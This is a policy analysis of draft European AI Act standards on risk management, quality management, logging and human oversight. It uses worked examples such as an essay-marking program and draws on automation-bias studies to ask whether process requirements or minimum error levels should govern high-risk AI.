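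An interference does not require any "material or immaterial detriment". In the draft's example, someone who accesses a person's information without consent interferes with that person's privacy, even if nothing else happens. An interference can also occur without the person's knowledge, as with covert surveillance.

The exam monitor films students in their bedrooms during every exam. If that counts as an interference with privacy, its probability is 100%, and a limit such as 1 in 500 is useless. Lawyers would instead ask whether the law allows the filming, whether the university needs it, and whether a less intrusive method would do. The answers depend on the system's design and purpose, not on its error rate. The university could, for instance, remove the interference by holding the exam in a hall, without changing the program.

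The draft distinguishes several kinds of right. Privacy is a qualified right, meaning the law permits interference with it under certain conditions. Nobody may limit an absolute right, such as the right not to be tortured, "under any circumstances". The only acceptable rate of interference with an absolute right therefore seems to be zero, but testing a sample cannot prove that the rate is zero.

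This matters for a program that helps officials assess asylum claims, because a wrong refusal could send someone back to torture. The provider cannot show that the trained program never makes this mistake, but it can restrict what the program does, for example with a hand-written rule that lets the program recommend acceptance or further inquiry but never refusal. An inspector could check that rule. Officials might still learn to treat "further inquiry" as a hint to refuse, so the provider would also have to study how they use the output.

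The draft also includes a category of privately enforceable rights, which private companies have an enhanced legal responsibility to protect. Other rights bind only states. The distinction matters in court, but Article 9 refers to fundamental rights in general, so a provider should not leave a right out of the analysis because it binds only states.

Annex C of the draft covers these rights in about five pages. One part covers how their protection varies, and another, about three pages long, covers how to set acceptability criteria for interferences. The draft thus separates interferences from the general procedure for setting criteria, which is sensible because the usual scale fits them poorly. But the annex is informative, so it can advise providers without binding them.

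Providers will need the advice. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that before the AI Act, nobody had used CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, to attest compliance with fundamental rights. In a reply to a Commission consultation, d.pia.lab (2025), a research group at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, complained that Article 9's notion of a risk to fundamental rights remained unclear. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five areas, including education and asylum, and found that many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to assess or reduce these risks systematically.

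In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed two technical reports that JTC 21 was preparing, one with a checklist for AI risk management and the other on assessing the impact on fundamental rights. Technical reports set no requirements, so neither would settle when an interference with those rights is acceptable.

### The medical device model

The scope statement of prEN 18228 closely follows that of ISO 14971, which also requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. Makers of pacemakers and infusion pumps have worked this way for many years. Their experience is the best argument that the approach can work, but most AI providers operate in a different setting.

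For many devices, other standards supply the missing thresholds. ISO 15197 requires at least 95% of a home glucose meter's readings to fall within 15 mg/dL of the reference value at low glucose concentrations, and within 15% at higher ones. A manufacturer who follows ISO 14971 cannot accept 80% and still meet ISO 15197. Notified bodies also review the risk files of many medical devices before sale. No standard comparable to ISO 15197 exists for exam monitors.

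If a risk exceeds the manufacturer's criteria and reducing it further is not practicable, ISO 14971 allows the manufacturer to weigh it against the medical benefit. The contents list of prEN 18228 has no heading for such an analysis. The comparison is more natural in medicine, because the patient who bears the risk of an operation usually also gets the benefit. With the exam monitor, the university benefits from less cheating, while honest students bear the risk of being wrongly reported.

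When CEN and CENELEC issued a European edition of ISO 14971 in 2012, its annexes listed several points on which the standard fell short of the medical device directives then in force. One was that the standard let manufacturers decide which risks were acceptable, while the directives required them to reduce all risks as far as possible. Companies that had followed the standard then had to do more to comply with the law. The words "as far as technically feasible" in Article 9 of the AI Act could lead to a similar reservation about prEN 18228.

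### Why ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not fit

JTC 21 could not adopt the existing international guidance on AI risk as it stood. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies the general guidelines of ISO 31000 to organisations that develop or use AI. ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are the organisation's own and the effect can be good or bad.

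This can reverse a decision. Suppose the exam monitor wrongly reports 200 students a year, five of them sue, and each case costs the company €20,000. Reviewers who would prevent most of the errors cost €400,000. A company that considered only its own finances would accept the expected loss of €100,000 and not hire the reviewers. Under Article 9, the relevant harm is the harm to all 200 students, including the 195 who never sue. ISO 31000 allows an organisation to make students' welfare one of its objectives but doesn't require it to.

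CEN-CENELEC state that prEN 18228 is not for managing risks that organisations face, and the standard covers ISO 31000 in a one-page annex. A company that already uses ISO/IEC 23894 can keep its meetings, registers and reporting lines, but it has to assess harm to other people separately.

### The enquiry and its unpublished result

The draft changed considerably before it reached the public. Trade unions contributed comments to the committee's internal ballot in June 2025, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. In February 2026, while a revised scope was awaiting approval, ETUC described a document with methods for determining whether a set of measures achieves an acceptable level of risk. The May draft's scope no longer mentions such methods. It states that providers set the criteria and that the document does not set the acceptable level of risk.

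The European enquiry ran until the end of July 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. National consultations closed at different times. SFS, the Finnish standards body, took comments from 10 May to 9 July, while the German consultation on the bilingual text continued until November, after the European vote.

Neither the result of the enquiry nor the comments are public. Under its procedures, CEN compiles the votes and comments one business day after an enquiry closes and sends them to its members, partner organisations and the Commission, among others. Anyone else therefore can't tell whether any country objected to leaving the level of acceptable risk to providers, or what the drafters replied.

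A poor enquiry result would not necessarily stop prEN 18228. ETUC reported that the draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support at its enquiry. CEN and CENELEC still adopted it less than six months later. CEN-CENELEC plan to publish prEN 18228 on 30 March 2027. That would leave about eight months for the Commission to cite it, and for providers to set their criteria and test against them, before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

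## Quality management, logging and human oversight: requirements on the organisation and its records

A provider has to keep many records, including its limit on acceptable risk. Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is the policies, procedures and responsibilities a company uses to make sure it carries out every necessary step and can prove it. The JRC wrote in 2024 that such a system, together with a conformity assessment before sale, would ensure compliance with all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The quality management system is therefore very important for a company that sells schools a program for marking pupils' essays, a high-risk use under Annex III. The program learned from essays that teachers had marked, so nobody wrote down what earns a good grade.

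EN 18286:2026, the first standard cited under the Act, sets out what the quality management system must contain. The published edition is for sale, but the complete enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), is public. JTC 21 revised the draft after the enquiry, so the final edition may differ in wording, numbering and coverage.

### What the quality management standard requires

In the draft, "quality" means compliance with the law. A note distinguishes this from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, in which quality also includes what customers expect. Under the draft's definition, the essay program would be of poor quality if it discriminated against some pupils, even if every school was happy with it.

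| Clause of the draft | What the provider must do | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Quality management system | Identify the legal requirements, choose a way to meet each one and control its documents | Whether every requirement has a planned measure and every document is current |
| 5. Management responsibility | Adopt a quality policy and assign responsibilities | Whether named people hold each role, including approval of risk controls |
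| 6. Planning | Set verifiable quality objectives | Whether the objectives exist and someone is responsible for them |
| 7. Support | Provide skilled staff and other resources, and communicate with authorities | Evidence of competence and procedures for answering requests |
| 8. Product realization | Manage risks, specify and test the system, manage data and write the documentation | Specifications, test plans, acceptance limits and results |
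| 9. Operation and control | Track versions, suppliers and changes, monitor systems in use, report serious incidents and correct faults | Change records, complaints and the dates of incident reports |
| 10. Performance evaluation | Review the quality management system at planned intervals | Review reports and the changes that followed |

The verification clause comes closest to addressing learned behaviour. The provider must write test plans that suit the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, and must include "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting the results. It must also describe the test conditions so that someone else can repeat the test. Testing is meant to ensure that the system meets its specifications, and the provider must act on any problems it finds. A company whose program misses its own limit therefore can't record the result and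 start selling without addressing the failure. But the company chooses the limit, the metric and the test essays, so the clause remains a process requirement.

The draft also requires the provider to turn the law into complete and unambiguous "definitions of explicit features" for each system. That is reasonable for hand-written software, but the essay company can specify a maximum error rate and not the right grade for every possible essay. So "complete" can only sensibly mean that the specification covers every subject the law mentions.

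For systems that keep learning after sale, the draft lets a provider describe expected changes in advance, with test methods and acceptance limits for each. This would suit a program that retrains every term on newly marked essays. However, the draft states only that the technical documentation "can" include this information. In a standard, "can" expresses a possibility, so a provider may leave out the limits and still conform. The provider would then have to review each change under the ordinary rules.

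### What Annex ZA covers

The table in Annex ZA of the enquiry draft lists the following coverage. The table in the published edition and the standard's citation in the Official Journal determine the actual presumption of conformity.

| Provision of the AI Act | Coverage in the October 2025 draft |
|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation | Covered |
| Article 17(1), first sentence: a quality management system that ensures compliance | Covered, but only as far as Article 17 itself covers the obligations |
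| Article 17(1)(a) to (f) and (h) to (m): the elements of the system, from compliance strategy to accountability | Covered |
| Article 17(1)(g): the risk management system | Covered if the provider uses a risk management system that complies with Article 9 |
| Article 17(2): implementation in proportion to the provider's size | Not covered |
| Article 72: post-market monitoring | Covered |

The annex has no separate rows for Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15, so it does not address whether the data are representative, the marks are accurate or the teachers can oversee the program. It also has no row for Article 73, on reporting serious incidents, although the draft covers the reporting procedures that Article 17 requires.

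The gap for Article 17(2) affects small companies most. The Act lets them scale their quality management system to their size, as long as they keep the required rigour and level of protection. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the draft sets no specific requirements based on company size, although the drafters paid some attention to avoiding requirements unsuitable for small firms. A five-person company therefore can't use the draft to show how much it may simplify its system.

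The draft also requires a provider to document, with objective evidence, how it meets each essential requirement that no cited standard or common specification covers. EN 18286 is the only standard cited so far, so a provider that adopts it today has to choose and justify its own measures for accuracy, robustness, data and oversight.

### Why JTC 21 did not use ISO/IEC 42001

According to Smith, the Commission's AI Office, which helps to implement the Act, indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001, the existing standard for AI management systems, was not fully aligned with the Act's final text. One reason is that the standard helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI, which for the essay company might include faster marking and lower costs. The Act instead requires the system to protect pupils' health, safety and fundamental rights, even if that makes marking slower.

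The other reason is that ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation leave out some of the controls in its annex if it justifies doing so. Smith points out that a harmonised standard may not allow a provider to make arbitrary decisions of this kind. Yet the verification clause in prEN 18286 gives the provider a similar freedom, because it requires a test with an acceptance limit but lets the provider choose the limit, even one that is easy to meet.

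Companies that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 can build on that work. The draft includes a clause-by-clause comparison of the two standards, adapts several passages from ISO/IEC 42001 and copies the one on documenting corrective action unchanged.

### A complete file and an untested group

Suppose the essay company tests its program on 2,000 typed essays. The program marks 5% of them at least one grade lower than the grade two teachers agreed on, which is within the company's limit of 6%. The company compares the results for boys and girls, and for pupils with different first languages, and finds no large differences. Every plan and result is signed, dated and easy to find.

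Nobody tested essays dictated to speech software, which schools allow for some pupils with dyslexia. These essays have longer sentences and unusual punctuation, and the program marks 40% of them too low. If 2% of the essays in schools are dictated, the overall rate is

0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 40% = 5.7%

and the program still meets its limit.

Some clauses of the draft could expose the fault before sale. Test plans have to suit the intended purpose, so an auditor who knows that schools allow dictation could reject a plan without dictated essays, but one who doesn't know this has no list of groups to check the plan against. The provider must also consider how accessibility for people with disabilities affects the skills its staff need. That might lead it to hire someone who has taught pupils with dyslexia, or only to add a training course.

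Consultation is the step most likely to prevent the fault. An informative annex advises providers to identify disadvantaged groups and talk to them from the start, and a dyslexia association would probably mention dictation at the first meeting. But the clauses only state that a provider "should consider" consultation, so a company can skip it and still conform. The separate draft on bias would help more, because it requires providers to identify groups at risk from a list of grounds that includes disability.

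Checking compliance with the clauses on document control, management roles and staff communication would not reveal the fault, because the evidence would be the same if the program marked every essay fairly.

Once schools use the program, the provider must carry out post-market monitoring. It must actively gather experience from use, draw on feedback from affected people and define what counts as a breach of its quality objectives. If the provider tracks only the overall error rate, it will see 5.7% and do nothing. Complaints could reveal more. Suppose the schools submit 50,000 essays a year, of which 1,000 are dictated, and one in 20 pupils graded too low complains.

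| | Dictated essays | Other essays |
|---|---|---|
| Essays marked | 1,000 | 49,000 |
| Marked too low | 400 | 2,450 |
| Complaints | 20 | about 122 |

Dictated essays are 2% of the total but the subject of 14% of the complaints. The company would notice this only if it knew which essays were dictated, and the draft does not require it to record that.

The rules on nonconformities help once someone discovers the problem. The company has to correct the fault, look for its cause, check for similar faults elsewhere and review whether the correction worked. If the low grades breach laws that protect fundamental rights, they may also be a serious incident, which the draft requires the provider to report within 15 days. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

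### Logging can be inspected because people design it

Hand-written code produces the logs that Article 12 requires, even in a system that uses learned parameters to mark essays. An inspector can submit 100 essays, change the software version halfway through and check that the log contains 100 entries with the correct times and versions. If an entry is missing, a programmer can find the line of code that caused the error.

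Logging is therefore well suited to outcome requirements. The Act itself sets some for remote biometric identification, where the log must record at least when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, which inputs produced a match and who verified the results.

JTC 21's draft on logging, prEN 18229-1, went to enquiry on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. StandICT.eu says it covers "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for organisations in any sector. SC 42 has drafted an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970. The Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model (a shared structure for the recorded data), for use with a risk management system. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international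 text had reached its final draft and that neither standard was finished.

Even a perfect log doesn't assess the program's behaviour. An entry might show that version 3.2 gave an essay a C at 14:02, but a teacher has to read the essay to learn that it deserved a B. Teachers can use logs to find the essays worth reading if the designers recorded the right facts. For example, one extra field marking dictated essays would let the company compare them with the other essays in minutes.

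That field could also suggest that a pupil has a disability, which is sensitive information. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists privacy, security and performance among the concerns that the international draft weighs against the usefulness of logs. A general standard can require a provider to record every mark and software version, but it can hardly list every characteristic that might later explain a failure, and requiring providers to record them all would harm privacy.

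### Whether people notice errors

Human oversight depends on both designed features and behaviour that has to be observed. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, disregard its output and interrupt it, where appropriate with a stop button. An inspector can press the button 50 times while the essay program is running and time each stop, but the button helps only if a teacher realises that something is wrong.

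People who work with automated advice often accept it too readily, a tendency called automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. They gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggested category was correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

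| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was correct | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were correct, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestions were wrong. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, which is probably more often than in a product on the market. If rarer errors are harder to notice, oversight in daily use could be worse than in the experiment.

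Article 14 also requires that overseers can remain aware of automation bias, and a provider might try to meet this with a warning or a course. In a randomised trial reported in 2025, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, and for half of the doctors the researchers had put errors into the advice for three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who saw the unaltered advice. The trial did not compare trained with untrained doctors, so the course may have reduced automation bias, but it did not eliminate it.

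At the same rates, teachers who reviewed all 400 of the low grades given to pupils who dictate their essays would leave 320 in place if they caught 20%, and about 216 if they caught 46%. Marking essays differs from reading mammograms, so the company would need its own measurement. It could mix essays with known wrong grades into the teachers' ordinary work and count how many they corrected.

For remote biometric identification, Article 14 generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second reviewer helps less if both tend to make the same mistakes. If each reviewer independently rejects 20% of wrong matches, together they reject 1 − 0.8², or 36%. If both accept the same wrong matches, together they still reject only 20%.

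The draft on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, was open for comment in Germany until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. Its scope has the same general wording as the logging draft's and does not show whether providers must test oversight with people. SC 42's project ISO/IEC 42105 also concerns human oversight, but it is titled as guidance, so it would not give a presumption of conformity.

A committee could require providers to report the share of planted errors that typical users catch, without choosing a required level for every sector. Providers would also report the number of users tested, how often errors occurred and how long each decision took. A hospital or school could then see whether "a person reviews every result" meant the person caught most errors or very few.

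### Who checks, and what prEN 18285 adds

The essay company assesses its own conformity, as do providers of most Annex III systems. Under the Act's procedure for internal control, it verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements and checks that its design process and post-market monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, without having to show any outside body the essays it used for testing.

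An assessment by a notified body goes further. According to Smith, the body examines the quality management documents, carries out continuing surveillance and reviews proposed changes to the quality management system. Under Annex VII, a notified body that is not satisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. For AI in products covered by Annex I, a July webinar by the British standards body and certification company BSI (2026) listed "AI models and datasets verification" alongside reviews of the documents and the management system. Verification can mean reading a test report or running the model, so how much it reveals depends on the assessor.

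BSI also presented certification to EN 18286 as one possible route to presumed conformity. But the presumption comes from complying with the cited standard, with or without a certificate. A certificate can still help the essay company convince schools that someone outside the company has examined its paperwork.

CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* sets out a neutrality principle, under which a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body must all be able to assess conformity with a standard. A school with enough essays could check an outcome requirement simply by repeating the company's test. To check a clause on internal reviews, it would need access to confidential files. If the clause requires something "appropriate", the company and the school may read the same file and still disagree about whether the requirement is met.

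The planned standard on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, could reduce such disagreements by prescribing how an assessor collects and judges evidence, but its text is not public. CEN-CENELEC describes a conformity assessment framework in an annex to the quality management draft, though the annex gives the number of the dataset standard, apparently by mistake. In this description, the assessor uses the quality management documents as evidence, checks that they include every element of Article 17 and evaluates whether the system "effectively implements all required processes". The description does not mention running the trained model.

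prEN 18285 could therefore do more, for example by requiring an assessor to choose some test cases that the provider has never seen. An assessor who brought 300 dictated essays would find that the program marked about 120 of them too low. But the assessor would first have to think of testing dictated essays, which the company had not done.

### The argument over process evidence

Supporters of process requirements can point out that an outcome requirement covers only the failures the drafting committee foresaw. A committee that had never heard of dictated essays would not set an error limit for them, but a duty to investigate complaints would cover problems with dictation, a new kind of keyboard or anything else. The duty also applies to both small classifiers and large language models, whereas a standard that set a limit for one technique might be obsolete before the committee finished the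 next edition.

Process requirements also catch omissions. A developer in a hurry may retrain the essay program and release it without repeating the tests, but someone will probably notice if the release procedure requires a signed test result. The draft also requires the provider to trace each version to every operator it has supplied. Without such records, even a very accurate program would be hard to recall. With them, when the company learns of the problem with dictated essays, it can immediately identify which schools have the faulty version.

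Makers of medical devices have worked under this approach since the 1990s. ISO 13485, the quality management standard for these devices, requires control of design, suppliers, complaints and corrective action. How much the standard contributes to device safety is hard to tell, because manufacturers must also meet product standards and supply clinical evidence. Their experience is therefore better evidence for combining process requirements with product tests than for relying on process requirements alone.

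The objection to process evidence is that it shows how diligent a company was, not how its program behaves. Careful companies may well build better programs on average, but a pupil receives a grade from one particular program. The presumption of conformity adds to the concern, because an authority that doubts a company's management system has to overcome a presumption based largely on documents, which are least informative about the tests nobody thought to run.

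The best-known warning also comes from medical devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland approved and monitored its quality system. According to a 2017 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, the inspectors made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all by appointment, and never examined the business records or had the implants inspected. The Court held that the directive then in force did not require these checks unless there was evidence that a device might not comply. Poly Implant Prothèse deliberately deceived its inspectors, whereas the essay company made an honest mistake, but in both cases examining the product could have revealed problems that the paperwork did not.

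The EU kept quality management for medical devices and added checks on the products. Its 2017 regulation requires notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples. The AI Act lets a notified body carry out additional tests of systems it has certified. The essay company has no notified body, so only a national market surveillance authority could officially test its program without warning, probably after the program had already marked thousands of essays.

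## What the standard-setters left open, and who should decide it

An authority that tests a trained system needs a threshold to judge the result against. The drafts on risk, bias and quality management leave that threshold to the provider, and no general draft on accuracy or robustness is public. If a committee simply ran out of time, it can finish its text next year, but more time alone will not help where nobody knows how to measure a property or where people disagree about how much error is tolerable.

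### Four reasons for a gap

| Reason | Documented example | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| No accepted method | prEN 18282 gives no guarantee against all possible attacks | New research |
| The level depends on the use | prEN 18281 leaves the metric to the user because the right one depends on the task | Levels for particular uses |
| No consensus | prEN 18283 lets providers choose between conflicting measures of bias | A decision by a body entitled to choose |
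| No time | The risk management group postponed a catalogue of risks | More drafters or a later deadline |

The risk catalogue is the clearest case of work left unfinished for lack of time. In December 2025, ETUC reported that the group drafting prEN 18228 had set aside earlier contributions to the catalogue so that it could finish the main standard sooner, and that it planned to return to them in 2026. The postponement doesn't show that AI risks are impossible to list.

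In its request, the European Commission conceded that drafters might be unable to consider every intended purpose. That concession concerns the variety of purposes and does not imply that nobody could set a level for a particular one, such as sorting emergency calls.

Other gaps are harder to classify. The scope of prEN 18228 states that it does not specify acceptable risk levels. This could reflect the variety of uses, a disagreement in the committee or a belief that the choice is political. The gap in the bias draft could also go in two rows of the table. It is mathematically impossible for an imperfect program to satisfy every measure of bias, but the committee could still have prescribed one measure for each kind of use. It may have failed to agree on one, or thought there were too many uses to cover.

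Disagreement is the hardest reason to document, because the committee's working papers are confidential. Outsiders see only traces of it, such as the more than 400 requests for reconsideration that the risk management draft received, according to ETUC. In these requests, experts ask the group to look again at how the editor handled a comment. They may have concerned anything from who sets the acceptable level of risk to punctuation.

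### The missing text on accuracy and robustness

JTC 21 had a draft on accuracy and robustness at the start of 2026. The table shows what happened to it and the rest of the prEN 18229 series.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | The series has two parts. Part 1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and Part 2 covers accuracy and robustness. Their enquiries are due to start on 23 January and 11 February. | ETUC |
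| 6 January 2026 | The Serbian comment period on Part 2 closes. | ISS |
| 28 and 30 January 2026 | The working group reviews the last objections to Part 2, which is then due to go to the Commission. | ETUC |
| 28 May 2026 | A new Part 1, on logging alone, goes to enquiry. | iTeh Standards |
| July 2026 | The series has three listed parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. | Portail Qualité |
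| 4 August 2026 | Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness, begin as new projects. | DIN |

The committee wrote a text on accuracy and robustness, revised it after comments and prepared to submit it, so it had not concluded that they are impossible to specify. The text then disappeared from the public lists for about half a year.

Neither DIN's entries nor Portail Qualité's data sheet gives a reason. The Commission may have objected. Its representatives had confirmed at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before its enquiry, and the draft dropped out at about that stage. JTC 21 may also have divided the series so that the parts that were ready, such as logging, would not have to wait for the rest. Both explanations could be true, and the dates alone cannot confirm either.

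The August start date may only record an administrative step, since a new part needs a new project number, and the drafters may be reusing most of the earlier text. But even logging, which is further along and much easier to specify, has a planned publication date of 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards. That is three months after the Commission's request expires, so the Commission will presumably have to extend or replace the request before JTC 21 can finish the parts on accuracy and robustness.

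### What the Commission found in the drafts

The Commission first reviewed all the drafts together in February 2025. About a dozen officials from its digital department and the JRC compared them with the checklist for harmonised standards. In its reply of 12 February 2026 to the Ombudswoman's inquiry, the Commission named three main problems: the "level of granularity" of the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. It did not say whether the requirements were too coarse or too fine. Too coarse seems more likely, because the JRC had warned against abstract requirements a few months earlier.

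A clause that lets a provider choose its own error limit does not fit that checklist well. Yet the Commission has cited EN 18286, whose enquiry draft contained such a clause on test results. If the published edition kept the clause, the Commission evidently accepts it in a standard on quality management, where the legal duty concerns the organisation. Such a clause would be harder to accept in a standard on accuracy, because the request asks for specifications that ensure an appropriate level of accuracy.

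The Commission was stricter about the cybersecurity draft. In late 2025 it reviewed the working draft and identified improvements the drafters had to make before the standard could give a presumption of conformity. ETUC described the result as a "comprehensive redrafting exercise", with a new version due before Christmas. The draft reached enquiry in May 2026. The list of improvements is not public, so it is unclear whether the Commission wanted firmer levels of protection or only clearer wording.

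At the Copenhagen meeting, the Commission's representatives also attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Around 200 people had registered for the meeting, so the shortage was presumably of people who could write a testable requirement for a trained system and had months to spend on it. The dataset draft still needed more contributions then. In October, CEN and CENELEC had responded to the delays by asking for a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC said it aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, but only the quality management standard was available by then.

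In the public record, a draft delayed by a shortage of experts looks the same as one delayed by a shortage of methods. If a group spends two years failing to write a test for robustness, its members may be too few or too busy, or nobody may know how to test for it yet.

### Where engineers have said that no method exists

Functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective functions such as emergency brakes, has the most explicit classification of what engineers can and cannot assure. Its general standard, IEC 61508, also shows how one document can set levels for very different uses.

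Suppose a manufacturer sells a million gas boilers, each with a function that shuts off the gas when combustion becomes dangerous. If each boiler needs this function about once in 50 years, it has to work about 20,000 times a year across all the boilers. The engineer works out how much the function must reduce the risk, and that determines which of the four safety integrity levels in IEC 61508 applies. The limits for functions that act rarely are as follows:

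| Safety integrity level | Failure rate must be below | Failures a year in the example, at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |

These figures apply to random hardware failures, such as a worn relay. Ordinary software does not wear out and its faults are there from the start, so the standard prescribes techniques for designing, reviewing and testing the code, with stricter ones at higher levels. Neither approach suits a trained network that recognises dangerous combustion from sensor readings, because the network does not wear out and reviewers cannot read its parameters as they would read code.

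ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that SC 42 published in 2024, deals with this problem by sorting AI technology into three classes:

- In Class I, engineers can develop and review the technology with existing functional safety standards.
- In Class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the technology the properties it needs.
- In Class III, the existing standards are not enough and engineers cannot identify a set of methods that would make up for it.

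The report combines these classes with the way a product uses the AI. A network that controls the gas shut-off by itself needs much stronger evidence than one that helps a technician diagnose faults or one that has no influence on the safety function.

A small network that reads four sensors might belong in Class II, because a verifier could prove properties over the full range of readings. A large model that judges the flame from video would be a candidate for Class III. The manufacturer can still use the large model if something simpler provides the protection. For example, a carbon monoxide sensor could close the valve at a fixed concentration whatever the model does. ISO/IEC TR 5469 describes arrangements like this, where a non-AI function supervises the trained one or keeps it within safe limits.

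The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to follow the report with requirements, guidance and worked examples, but Portail Qualité still listed it as under development in July 2026. Even when finished, the series will be of limited use for most systems in Annex III, because no simple device can detect errors such as a program marking an essay too low, whereas a sensor can detect carbon monoxide independently of the network.

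### The argument for minimum levels

People who want the standards to set minimum levels argue from the presumption of conformity. If a cited standard lets the provider choose the metric, the limit and the test data, the authority has to presume that the provider's own choices satisfy the law. Providers save money when the limit is easy to meet, and for most Annex III systems no outside body checks the choice before sale.

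The presumption of conformity applies only to what the citation covers. EU law allows the Commission to restrict a citation, so it could cite a standard for its measuring methods but not for the adequacy of the chosen level. An authority could then challenge a limit of 1 wrong accusation in 500 exams without first rebutting the presumption. This would remove much of the danger, but providers would lose the certainty that makes a harmonised standard worth following.

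The premise about incentives is hard to dispute in general, although some providers will set strict limits to win customers or avoid lawsuits. Most of the disagreement is about an unstated premise, that a committee can choose a sensible minimum and is entitled to.

### Levels that depend on the use

Opponents reply that the tolerable error rate varies by use, so any general figure would be too strict for some systems and too lax for others. Bisconti and Galisai make the same point. It is a good argument against a single number, but it does not rule out a set of levels. IEC 61508 covers both railway signals and chemical plants with one set of levels, because the use determines which level applies.

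JTC 21 has written something similar in its logging draft, which iTeh Standards publishes in part. The provider must answer questions about the hazardous situations it has identified, and its answers determine which extra requirements apply. For example, if the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify and attribute it.

A general accuracy standard could use the same structure. Where an error is irreversible and the person affected cannot contest it in time, the standard could require the upper confidence limit of the error rate to be below a fixed maximum. Less serious errors would have a higher maximum or none. Providers would still classify their own systems, but an assessor can check whether an error is reversible more easily than whether an error rate of 1 in 500 is reasonable.

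Sector-specific standards are the other answer. EN 81-20, the European safety standard for lifts, limits a closing door to 150 newtons of force and 10 joules of kinetic energy, or 4 joules if the device that detects people in the doorway has failed. A manufacturer could replace that device with a camera and a trained network, and the limits on the door would still protect passengers when the network missed someone.

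Few of JTC 21's listed projects are of this kind. The accuracy documents divide the field by technique, into computer vision and language processing, so a limit for computer vision would have to suit both a factory camera and a border checkpoint. Portail Qualité lists one project on risk management in critical digital infrastructure, an Annex III use, but it is only a technical report. ETUC says the health care industry is very active in AI standardisation, and reported a ballot in early 2026 on a proposed SC 42 technical specification about bias in AI that health organisations buy and use.

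Products under Annex I also have experienced committees, and since the 2026 amendments the Commission might make a further request covering them. Recruitment, exams and public benefits have much less tradition of measured product requirements, so their sector standards would probably come last.

### Levels as political choices

Writing a standard for every use would not remove the other objection to minimum levels. Suppose a benefits office uses a program to choose which claims to investigate for fraud. The office receives 100,000 claims a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and the program's provider can set either of two cut-offs.

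| | Higher cut-off | Lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims found | 500 | 800 |
| Honest claimants investigated | 500 | 4,000 |

A standard that required such programs to find 80% of fraudulent claims would force the provider to choose the lower cut-off. The office would catch 300 more frauds and investigate 3,500 more honest people, about 12 for each extra fraud. Statistics can't establish whether this exchange is worthwhile, because that depends on how much the investigations hurt people and how much the public minds fraud.

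Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, recognised this when she opened her inquiry in September 2025. Her letter to the Commission's president, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, said the standards bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, wants firmer limits. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, it insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. A standard that set a tolerated error rate for a program that evaluates employees would come close to such regulation.

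Critics conclude from these premises that a private committee should not set the level. But if the standard doesn't set it, the provider will, and the provider is just as private and has more to gain from a lax limit. The argument supports having a public body set the level much better than it supports leaving the level open.

A stronger argument for leaving the level open is that a bad common level could do more harm than one company's bad choice. A provider's own limit binds nobody else, and courts and authorities can reject it, whereas a level in a cited standard gives legal protection to every provider that meets it. If a committee allowed exam-monitoring systems 1 wrong accusation in 500 exams, authorities would find it hard to act against a company at that rate, even if better products made a tenth as many errors.

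This risk is smaller for technical decisions. A committee of engineers can decide how to draw a test sample, which confidence limit to report and how to count an error, because other engineers can demonstrate its mistakes. But it is better for people whom voters can remove to decide how many honest claimants an office may investigate for each fraud it finds.

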